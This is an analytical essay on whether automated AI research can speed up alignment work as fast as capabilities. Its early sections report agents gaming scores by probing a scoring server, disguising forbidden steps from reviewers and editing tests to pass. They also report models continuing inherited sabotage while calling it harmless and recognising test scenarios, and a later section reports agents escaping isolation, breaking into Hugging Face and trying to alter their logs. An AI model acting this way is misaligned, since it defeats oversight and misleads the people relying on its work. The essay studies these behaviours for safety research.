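A good result from an automated researcher may be misleading for three main reasons. The agent may have gamed the score, its work may contain a persuasive mistake, or the agent may be working against the people who rely on it.

Wen and colleagues saw many cases of agents gaming the tasks. The mathematics task was to judge whether answers were correct, and one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could do well without solving the problem of weak supervision. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

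The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat data, which was harder to game, for their main result.

Chen and colleagues had stricter controls and found less cheating. Their monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

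The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases. A model may overlook tricks that seem reasonable to another copy of itself.

Even a method that doesn't game the score can raise it without making a model safe in use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a model could pass every audit after alignment training and later regain the old fault.

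### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI.

Before using a new model, developers would need an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely the model is to be scheming. Researchers have to base this estimate on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and studies of the model's internal workings, and judge how much that evidence reveals about the model's behavior outside the laboratory.

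Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria doesn't by itself make a task hard to supervise. For example, people can't easily write down rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but they can tell whether an AI has recognized one.

On hard-to-supervise tasks, training on human approval can make errors harder to find, because it discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

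Combining many studies is also difficult because their errors may be related. Suppose ten studies each look for signs of scheming, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study fail. The chance of missing the scheming is then at least 5 percent, even if the agents produce many more studies of the same kind. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions because they have the same training.

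In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers might discover that a safety assessment was mistaken only after a misaligned system is in use, when it may be too late to correct the mistake.

AI models already sometimes misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. People could detect these cases because they knew that the tasks were impossible. There is much less evidence about errors that survive careful review, which are hard to count. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying such errors by having non-experts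 supervise AI on tasks that experts can check afterward.

### Whether people can still check the work

A year earlier, Carlsmith had given several reasons for more optimism. One is that the first automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, so people don't yet have to evaluate a superintelligence's work. Researchers judge each other's work at that level all the time. Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think people could recognize a good solution.

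He acknowledges that a human colleague is easier to trust because they are usually trying to do good research. Reviewers have less evidence of that with an AI, so they need to check the work itself more closely. AI can help, for example by splitting a large question into smaller ones. People can also evaluate the process that produced the work. If an AI is reliable on many questions with known answers, and researchers understand its internal workings well enough to expect the same elsewhere, they have some reason to trust it on questions they can't check.

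Bowkis and colleagues find both approaches unfinished. When a safety assessment is split into smaller judgments, those judgments may still be difficult, and existing methods don't provide a way to recombine them if their errors are related. Reliability on questions researchers can check is useful evidence only if it carries over to the questions they can't check, and they can't directly measure whether it does.

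Carlsmith's strongest reply is that people can evaluate most experimental alignment work about as well as work in other sciences. The August experiment fits that view fairly well, because people could test each method on new benchmarks and larger models without having to trust the agents' explanations. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly for this reason.

The main disagreement is about the final safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it to build a first trustworthy automated researcher. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of it as the research grows in volume and complexity. They seem right that good scores on separate faults do not amount to a safety assessment. But their argument is weaker for the near future, because in their description of early automation,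 people still set the targets and combine the evidence.

### Models that undermine the research

So far the argument has assumed that the AI is trying to do what people ask. A misaligned model could sabotage safety research by introducing errors, or hold back its best ideas. Holding back may be harder to notice than errors. If a model offers a method that closes 40 percent of the gap when it could have offered one that closes 80 percent, people see a useful result and have no reason to suspect anything is missing.

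UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports on tests of four Claude models in 297 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a research task inside an imaginary AI company, and some of the research threatened the model's continued operation. No model sabotaged the work on its own initiative. Earlier models had often refused to help with safety research, but the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never did.

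The researchers also gave the models tasks in which an earlier AI had already begun to sabotage the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65 percent of the time although its private reasoning showed otherwise, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Models rarely inherit sabotaged work in practice, but they could in a laboratory where many agents share projects.

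These results are mildly reassuring about current models, but less so because the models can recognize the tests. All four could reliably distinguish UK AISI's test scenarios from real use when asked to, and a model planning sabotage would have good reason to behave well in a test.

Carlsmith thinks that AI systems able to do expert-level alignment research might not scheme at all, especially if they arrive soon and resemble present models. Researchers could also give them narrow, short-term tasks that don't require long-term goals. He would use models that might still be scheming only temporarily, and only for work that people can check without trusting the model. This restriction again favors experiments over conceptual research. Checking the work doesn't reveal ideas that a model withholds, so researchers would need separate ways to draw out its full ability.

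### No measure of the overall speed-up

By late 2026, no developer or outside evaluator appeared to have published a measurement of how much AI had sped up safety research overall. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but that estimate was about the general abilities of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's March staff survey covered all its research teams together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives no separate figures for safety teams. It reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the company's research organization, and that each researcher was running more experiments. OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

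In a forum post, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher guessed that 6 to 12 months of better tools might make the work 1.5 to 2 times faster. The researcher had expected a larger speedup until the project moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour then took more than three, and the results became harder to interpret.

Chen and colleagues expect the same problem to slow automated research. Their five agents made about 150 attempts in a run of up to 48 hours, or roughly 30 each. If a fault showed up only after an AI had worked for two days, 30 consecutive attempts would take each agent 60 days. More agents and chips could run some attempts in parallel, but each agent would then learn less from earlier results. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

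The two experiments show how agents perform on selected tasks, but not how much of safety research consists of such tasks, and nobody has good figures for that share. If it were 30 percent and AI did those tasks instantly, safety research would become about 1.4 times faster (1 / 0.7). At 70 percent, it would become about 3.3 times faster.

A company could get a better estimate by giving two groups of safety researchers the same projects, one group with AI and one without, and letting both test and revise their ideas. Some of the projects would have to require researchers to first work out what to measure. Otherwise the result would apply only to the part of safety research that AI already does well.

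## What advances in other sciences would do for each side

AI that speeds up other sciences also affects AI research, because capabilities and safety researchers both use results from outside their own fields. Capabilities research would mainly gain computing power, from better chips, more factories and cheaper energy. Safety research would mainly gain knowledge, such as theorems, tools for checking software and better ways to judge research. Researchers can use a theorem as soon as they understand it, without the wait for manufacturing that a new chip design requires.

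### Three feedback loops

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the work of improving AI. Forethought distinguishes three kinds. In the first, AI improves only software, and the number of chips stays roughly the same. In the second, AI also improves chip technology, including the machines and processes for making chips. In the third, AI and robots also build the factories, so the number of chips grows faster too.

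The table shows what has to happen before an improvement benefits AI researchers. The delays are rough figures for today's industry.

| Loop | What AI improves | Steps before AI research benefits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, tools around the model | Tests, sometimes a new training run | Days to months |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Prototypes, manufacturing, installation in data centers | About a year or more |
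| Chip production | The number of factories, machines and power plants | Construction, then all the steps above | Several years |

AI can shorten the thinking in each loop much more than it can shorten the building, so the gap between the software loop and the other two may widen as AI improves.

A company can also apply a software improvement to every chip it already owns. *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites a case from OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses the next words so that the large model can check several at once. The resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 percent. A company could then run about 15 percent more AI researchers on the same chips.

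A better chip design only affects chips made afterward. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and buys another 100 every year. An algorithm that needs half the compute has the same effect as immediately doubling the whole stock. A design that makes each new chip twice as fast, but takes a year to reach production, adds nothing in the first year. After two years the company has 400 units instead of 300, a gain of a third.

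The slower loops still matter because a fixed stock of chips may limit how far the software loop can go.

Materials science and energy research contribute to the two hardware loops, but each has its own delays. Chip factories can't use a new material until it has been made and tested, and a cheaper kind of power plant takes time to build. Data centers also need chips, electricity and cooling together, so a breakthrough in one does little where another is scarce.

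There is little public evidence on whether AI has sped up physical technologies. METR's survey of discoveries includes cost curves for some of them, but the data end in 2013, so they serve only as a baseline from before AI. The survey also notes that Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less helpful with requests aimed at frontier AI development, including the design of AI chips. This may slow outsiders who rely on that model, though a chip company can use other models.

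### What more chips do to the relative pace

Hardware progress tends to favor capabilities research even if companies divide the new chips fairly. In the invented two-field example, AI raised research labor tenfold, and safety research sped up 2.3 times as much as capabilities research because it depended less on compute. If better hardware then gave each field four times as much compute, that ratio would fall to 1.4. With ten times the compute, each field would have ten times as much of everything it needs, so both would speed up tenfold and safety would lose its lead.

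Safety research supposedly has an advantage because it needs less compute than capabilities research, so the advantage disappears when compute becomes plentiful. If the advantage is real, it should be largest after AI has made research labor cheap but before AI-driven advances in hardware have had time to expand the supply of compute.

### What mathematics can do for alignment theory

Debate is one proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about whether a claim is true, and a person decides who wins. One known problem is that a debater can sometimes defend a false claim with an argument whose flaw the other debater can't find efficiently.

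*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that avoid this problem for some kinds of claims. The rules use an idea from query complexity, the part of theoretical computer science that studies how many facts one has to look up to answer a question. The first debater splits a claim into smaller ones. If the second debater shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debaters repeat the process on it until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

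Suppose a conclusion is true if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater says that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so the debater must be wrong about at least a sixth of all papers. Checking a random paper from the supposed two thirds will then expose an error with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. But if the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, the rules forbid the argument as too fragile, because a single error would overturn it and the second debater would have to check all 50.

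If each step of a debate has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim, a debate d steps deep exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would expose it 95 percent of the time. Each debate needs at most one human judgment, so this would take at most about 190 judgments. If every claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking every claim at the lowest level would take 970,299.

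Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that use people only as a source of verdicts can do much better on the same problem. Alignment researchers can learn from this proof which assumption they have to change to make further progress.

The proof also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI learns from verdicts when some are wrong. They constructed cases in which a learner makes only d mistakes in total if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, k wrong answers add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. A theorem about debate with a perfect judge may therefore guarantee little when the judge is only usually right, though these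 are worst cases and don't show how debate would perform in practice.

### AI-produced mathematics in alignment research

Automated mathematics might produce many results like the work on sensitive debates, but that work's acknowledgments list no help from AI. Clear public examples of AI-produced mathematics in alignment research are hard to find.

Some alignment researchers expected more. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from around the start of 2025, predicted that AI would soon write near-superhuman proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It urged alignment theorists to spend the next two or three months preparing.

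AI can now produce such proofs cheaply. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten mathematical problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem and published Lean versions of the results. It did not say how many problems the model failed to solve. Scientific American reports that two cryptography papers submitted on the same day proved the same result, and that both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. A researcher from each team had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month.

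In these cases, AI received a precise question that experts already considered important. Alignment theory has fewer such questions, and the team that David Africa described has yet to find them for most of its research agendas. Carlsmith points out that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from formally defining intuitive ideas such as honesty. A computer can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition captures the intuitive idea.

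The best-documented attempt to get around this is a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. ARC wants to predict a neural network's behavior from its internal structure, because testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, a test with a million random inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

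The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that turns a small part of this aim into a measurable problem. Contestants receive the random weights of a small network and have to estimate each neuron's average activity more accurately than they could by running a comparable number of inputs through it. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to find methods that work on trained networks, which it calls remarkably hard.

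AI seems to have done much of the work. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, used AI to digest them and notes that much of this literature was AI-assisted. One contestant replied that AI tools had done most of the work on their own entry, and regretted asking Claude to try 200 ideas instead of understanding the problem well enough to find a new one.

The results improved the scores more than the theory. ARC's own approach calculates statistics of the network's activity layer by layer. Its more detailed version gave a 46-fold gain in 4-layer networks but only a 1.3-fold gain in the first phase's 32-layer networks. The best published entries relied heavily on improved ways of sampling inputs. One contestant found that multiplying the estimates from a simpler version of ARC's approach by about 0.992 cut the squared error to a third, but nobody has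 derived why this number works. The leading entries, whose methods are unpublished, had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published ones. They may use a new idea, or they may partly match the random errors in the contest's answer key.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated some of this. It encourages contestants to use AI, but its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) reserve a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding. ARC says there that it is less interested in fine-tuned constants and "opaque LLM-optimized code". That prize depends on ARC's judgment, so even when work in alignment theory has a clear score, people still have to decide whether a high-scoring method taught them anything.

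*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post on LessWrong.ru (2026), is a smaller example. It is about players whose present and future selves work against each other. The post came out of MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, and its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI.

Mathematics helps capabilities research as well as safety research. Li and colleagues note that automatically checkable proofs are one of the training signals behind recent progress in AI capabilities. Developers have also trained models in mathematics with a method similar to debate, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. ARC's estimation method can be used to train networks too. So if theoretical work takes less effort, both fields could speed up, and capabilities would probably benefit first wherever the theory makes a measurable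 task easier.

### Verified software and unclear specifications

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written statement of what it must and must not do. It has been too laborious for most software. If AI makes it easy, one clear benefit for safety would be in AI control, where developers could prove, for instance, that an AI agent's isolated environment never lets it write files outside one folder.

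Such a proof rules out a class of escapes, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the hardware works as assumed. But it covers only what is in the specification. The agent could still put a harmful program in the permitted folder and persuade a person to run it. Developers could extend the specification to forbid harmful programs, but they would have to define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof.

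AI systems already exploit gaps of this kind. Li and colleagues mention models that were supposed to write working code but instead edited the tests to always pass. A proof would stop a model from passing off faulty code as meeting the specification, but the model could still find an unwanted solution that meets every written requirement.

Verification should therefore help most with security, where people can often say exactly what must not happen. It helps much less in determining whether a model shares its developers' goals, because nobody can yet define that as a property of the model's weights. Better security also protects AI companies' code and products, so the companies have commercial reasons to pay for it.

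### Neuroscience

Neuroscience could give interpretability researchers ideas about how networks of neurons represent concepts or goals. But interpretability researchers can record every value inside an AI model, change any of them and repeat the test exactly, while neuroscientists have very limited access to a living brain. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who expects much from neuroscience, given enough time and effort, should expect considerably more from interpretability. On that view, safety research would lose little if automation reached neuroscience late.

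Neuroscience might matter more by helping to make whole brain emulation possible, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated researchers might think much faster than people while keeping human values, so alignment research would depend less on AI systems that people can't yet trust. Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation but doubts that it would be ready in time unless capabilities research slowed down a great deal. AI could speed up the brain science, but scanning and testing would still take physical work.

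### Practice in judging AI-produced research

Carlsmith thinks automating science broadly would also help by teaching people how to judge research done by AI. Physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge each other's work by its quality rather than by a single number. Anyone who wants AI to do biology as well as the best biologists has to find a way to tell good work from work that only looks good, and experimental alignment research has much the same problem.

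Many people want AI to cure diseases, so they will put a lot of money and effort into making it do so. If they succeed, alignment researchers could use the same methods, along with a record of where those methods failed. Carlsmith would be more optimistic about automating alignment research if such sciences were successfully automated, provided that the difficulties are comparable and the AI isn't scheming.

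Some of this practice has started, and it takes a lot of expert time. For First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. One organizer told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". In the study of open-ended research by Kirgis and colleagues, the original researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to weaknesses that included drifting away from instructions and misjudging what a publishable paper requires. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra showed nearly all of the same weaknesses. Reviewers in other fields, including alignment, can check for them.

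Carlsmith also worries that these methods may come too late, because companies may automate capabilities research well before biology or physics. By the time other sciences have produced good ways to judge AI's work, much of the time for alignment research could be gone, and the AI systems doing that research might be advanced enough that scheming is a serious risk.

The lessons may also carry over imperfectly. Mistakes in other sciences often do less harm, so methods that are good enough there might not be good enough for alignment. Scientists also rarely have to deal with colleagues who are trying to mislead the whole field. Carlsmith asks whether a team of biologists somewhat better than the best human biologists could convince others, wrongly, that it had cured cancer. He thinks experiments and formal proofs make such deception much harder than it would be in a purely verbal argument.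 This is somewhat reassuring for experimental alignment research, but not for conceptual alignment research, which concerns Carlsmith most and which biology would give people little practice in judging.

### Which sciences come first

The order in which AI automates the sciences could decide whether safety research benefits in time. In the earlier example, capabilities research has six years of work left before a dangerous system and safety research has five, both at the pace of research without AI. The speed-ups applied to it below are invented.

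Suppose companies automate AI research first. Capabilities research immediately runs at three times its old pace. Safety research runs at only 1.5 times its old pace for two years, because people can't yet judge much of what AI produces, and then also reaches three times. The dangerous system arrives after 24 months and the safety methods after 32, eight months too late. The relative pace of safety research rises from one half to one only when the dangerous system has already arrived.

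Now suppose that AI automates all sciences at once. Chips and engineers are spread over more fields, so capabilities research runs at only twice its old pace. Safety research also doubles its pace, helped by evaluation methods from other sciences. The safety methods arrive after 30 months and the dangerous system after 36. But broad automation also speeds up chip technology. If better chips arrive after two years and raise capabilities research to four times its old pace, without helping safety research, the dangerous system arrives after 30 months, at the same time as the safety methods.

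Broad automation therefore favors safety research at first, because knowledge spreads faster than hardware, but the advantage may not last. Automating AI research first is less harmful if experimental alignment research speeds up too, as Cotton-Barratt expects when the metrics are good. If safety research in the first case ran at three times its old pace from the start, its methods would arrive after 20 months, four months early.

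By late 2026, AI had sped up mathematics and the work of leading AI companies, while progress in most laboratory sciences was still held up by experiments. Safety researchers could therefore already get proofs easily, but they had little experience from other sciences in judging AI's work on questions without a clear answer. Mathematics provides less of that experience as more proofs come with a Lean version that a computer can check.

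## The parts of safety work that take calendar time

Even if AI sped up capabilities and safety research equally, safety could fall behind, because some safety work takes months or years no matter how many researchers work on it. Capabilities research has slow steps too, so the outcome depends on which field has more of them and which can avoid them more easily.

### Chains that extra researchers can't shorten

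Serial time is the time a chain of steps takes when each step needs the result of the one before. The alignment researcher Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that alignment research is more likely to run out of serial time than of researchers.

He imagines that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of those person-years into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years form four 25-year chains of work that must be done in sequence, so that part would take 25 years whether four people or four thousand worked on it.

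Suppose AGI is 26 years away, one year more than the chains need. A piece of research then completes all 900 divisible person-years of alignment work but also brings AGI two years closer. AGI now arrives after 24 years, one year before the chains are finished. Although the research did nine tenths of the alignment work and used up less than a tenth of the time, it made alignment miss a deadline it would otherwise have met. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that work that helps both fields does good as long as it advances alignment more than capabilities.

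The example also shows a weakness of relative pace as a measure, which is that it treats each field's progress as a single quantity. If AI made the divisible work ten times faster without affecting the chains, alignment research would seem to speed up a great deal but would finish no sooner.

Soares expects that many people can study the behavior of existing models at the same time, but that theoretical work is hard to divide. In his view, fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation of researchers finds better ones, and if alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will hardly be enough. The agents that reduced known faults in small models did mostly divisible work, so their success is little evidence that AI could speed up research whose steps must happen in order.

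*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made a similar argument about the economy. Yudkowsky thought safe AI would take more mathematics and insight, while developers of unsafe AI could assemble it from many separate pieces and rely more on computing power, so slower economic growth would give safety research more time.

Soares's numbers are only an illustration. One commenter on his post objects that the argument assumes safety requires a complete theory of alignment. Practical methods might be enough if they keep each generation of AI safe enough to help align the next, and engineers can divide that kind of work more easily than theoretical work. Another commenter replies that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle.

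The argument also assumes that capabilities research has shorter chains of insights. If AGI needed a 25-year chain too, speeding up the divisible parts of capabilities research would not bring it closer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appears to doubt that safety research is harder to divide than capabilities research, according to an answer in the forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. Soares's assumption looks plausible if Anthropic is right that most progress in AI comes from scaling up known methods and fixing what breaks.

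### Whether faster thinking solves the problem

AI can supply more researchers and also researchers who think faster, and faster thinking shortens a chain of research steps that must be done in order. If a 25-year chain consisted entirely of thought, AI that thought 30 times as fast as people would finish it in ten months. Soares's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to purely theoretical work.

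Faster thinking helps less if the chain includes waiting. If 5 of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments or other people, the chain still takes 5 years and 8 months. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only those 8 months.

Some of that waiting happens inside computers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that training runs and experiments include calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to shorten each one. He compares this to doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

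Economists' standard models leave this out by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. AI agents may raise the ceiling considerably, since new copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and share all their code and records. But if the ceiling then rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers, an intelligence explosion could be slower or might not happen at all. That would slow both capabilities and safety research, and leave more time for the safety work that depends on people.

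New copies of an AI may also be a poor substitute for the new generation of researchers that Soares describes. The copies have no careers invested in an old theory, but they share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a large team of identical Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein alongside Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, although AI teams are much less varied today.

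### Waiting for events and for people

Developers learn some things about an AI system only by watching people use it. Running more copies can sometimes shorten the wait. If a fault occurs at random about once in a thousand months of use, 3,000 copies running for one month have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. But if a fault appears only after an agent has worked on the same project for six months, 3,000 copies will still take six months to reveal it. Developers could speed this up with a simulation, but current models can often tell tests from real use.

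Society also learns from accidents. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, people first encountered weaker versions of cars and guns and learned from harms they could manage. If AI made five years of progress in one year, people might miss such warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord considers this a danger even if the acceleration is temporary.

Human review is another slow step. Chan and colleagues, in their March 2026 paper on measuring the automation of AI research, compare how much oversight the research needs with how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to check. A company may also employ fewer people who could check them, and they may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Each decision also matters more if the next model is a bigger step forward.

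Automation can help with oversight too. It frees researchers from routine work, and AI agents leave much fuller records than people do. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. Chan and colleagues compare this to modern programming languages, which let people write complicated software without following every instruction the machine executes. The comparison is reasonable for routine work but weaker for a safety assessment, because programmers can usually rely on their tools, while reviewers still have to find out whether they can rely on the AI.

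Reviewers then have to agree on what the evidence shows. As described earlier, experienced safety researchers often disagreed even about short research proposals, and discussion only partly resolved their disagreements. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled again, the company would advance twice as far during a review that long, and the findings would be more out of date when they appeared.

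Standards and laws take longer still, and they may not speed up along with AI. Chan and colleagues write in the March paper that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and develop responses. Governments in a hurry could pass rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. But rapid progress could also persuade governments to act sooner, and AI could help them by making better forecasts.

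Chan and colleagues argue in their September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion that protective measures often depend more on slow physical steps than the dangers do. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, where attack and defense are both mostly digital, defense could keep pace with attack. For slower fields, the paper recommends that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, since an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

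Companies also need time to organize automated safety research. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI is good enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that this is a mistake because useful automated alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity, which more capable AI doesn't automatically bring. Anthropic's experiments are partial evidence against this view, because the agents began producing useful methods within hours. But people had already built the benchmarks, auditing tools and scoring systems, which supports the claim that institutions have to prepare.

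### What capabilities researchers have to wait for

Training runs can take three months or more, and building data centers and chip factories takes years. If a company spends three months on research for each new model and three months on training it, making the research ten times faster shortens the cycle from 6 months to 3.3, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

Companies can avoid some of this wait. Chan and colleagues mention that a company can keep improving an existing model with further training, or use more efficient methods to get a new model to a given level sooner, but they don't know how far either approach can go. Safety researchers can take similar shortcuts by testing early versions of a model or reusing an old safety assessment, but these may miss the problem they are looking for. When a shortcut in capabilities research fails, the company will usually notice that the model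 is no better.

The earlier example, with a dangerous system six years away and safety methods five years away, shows why slow steps on both sides matter. Suppose AI can't shorten one of the five years of safety work, but speeds up all other work in both fields equally. The table gives the months until the system and the methods arrive.

| Speed-up of other work | Safety methods | Dangerous system, no fixed time | Dangerous system, one fixed year |
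|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 times | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 times | 17 | 7 | 18 |

If only safety research includes a year of work that AI can't shorten, a threefold speed-up is enough to make the safety methods late. If capabilities research also includes such a year, the methods still come first, but their lead shrinks from twelve months to about one as the speed-up reaches tenfold. Long training runs therefore protect people only if companies can't avoid them.

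### Why the middle period may be the most dangerous

The amount of safety work needed also changes as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the safety tax as the investment in safety, relative to capabilities, that developers need to make to stay safe, and describes how it varies with how capable the technology is. Cotton-Barratt writes that a peak of 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to manage, while a peak at which safety needed a thousand times as much investment as capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden rise would also be harder to handle than a gradual one.

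Cotton-Barratt (*AI safety tax dynamics*, 2024) expects the safety tax to be low at first, highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and lower again after that. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. They would have trouble gaining independent power or secretly running a leading AI laboratory, which needs enormous compute. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers and earlier AI systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of making it safe. Developers might then be able to build systems that think safely by design and need little supervision.

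The middle period is also when one field is most likely to get far ahead of another, because AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. Before this period, people do much of the work of automating research, so no field can get far ahead. After it, AI can automate every field well, and each field's pace depends mostly on how much compute it gets and how quickly its ideas get harder to find.

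Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the argument is symmetric, because safety research could get ahead instead. He expects capabilities research to lead because it has better metrics, and because good alignment work may require a kind of philosophical competence that capabilities research doesn't. He suspects that AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could rely on its own judgment instead of simple metrics, so the advantage of having better metrics would fade as AI improved.

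AI in late 2026 already shows some of this unevenness. It has solved famous mathematical problems but is still poor at judging which safety research is worth doing.

Cotton-Barratt's claim that early systems are fairly safe now looks less secure than when it was made. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident doesn't refute Cotton-Barratt's claim, because the agents were far from having an independent base of power, but it shows that agents can defeat containment before they are superintelligent.

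He says he isn't very confident about where the peak lies. If he is right, a company could move chips to safety research within days, but it couldn't train experienced reviewers or obtain new laws as quickly. The reviewers and laws would have to be ready before the tax rose.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Faster progress would also get people through the dangerous period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development often lowers the total risk of an existential catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

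Their argument depends on a distinction that Gan's model also makes, between danger that builds up each month and danger that comes with each step forward. Nuclear weapons are an example of the first kind, since they could destroy civilization at any time while countries have them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Nick Bostrom called the second kind "step risk" and Toby Ord called it "transition risk".

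For danger per month, let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the danger per unit of time at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The total danger, X, is:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

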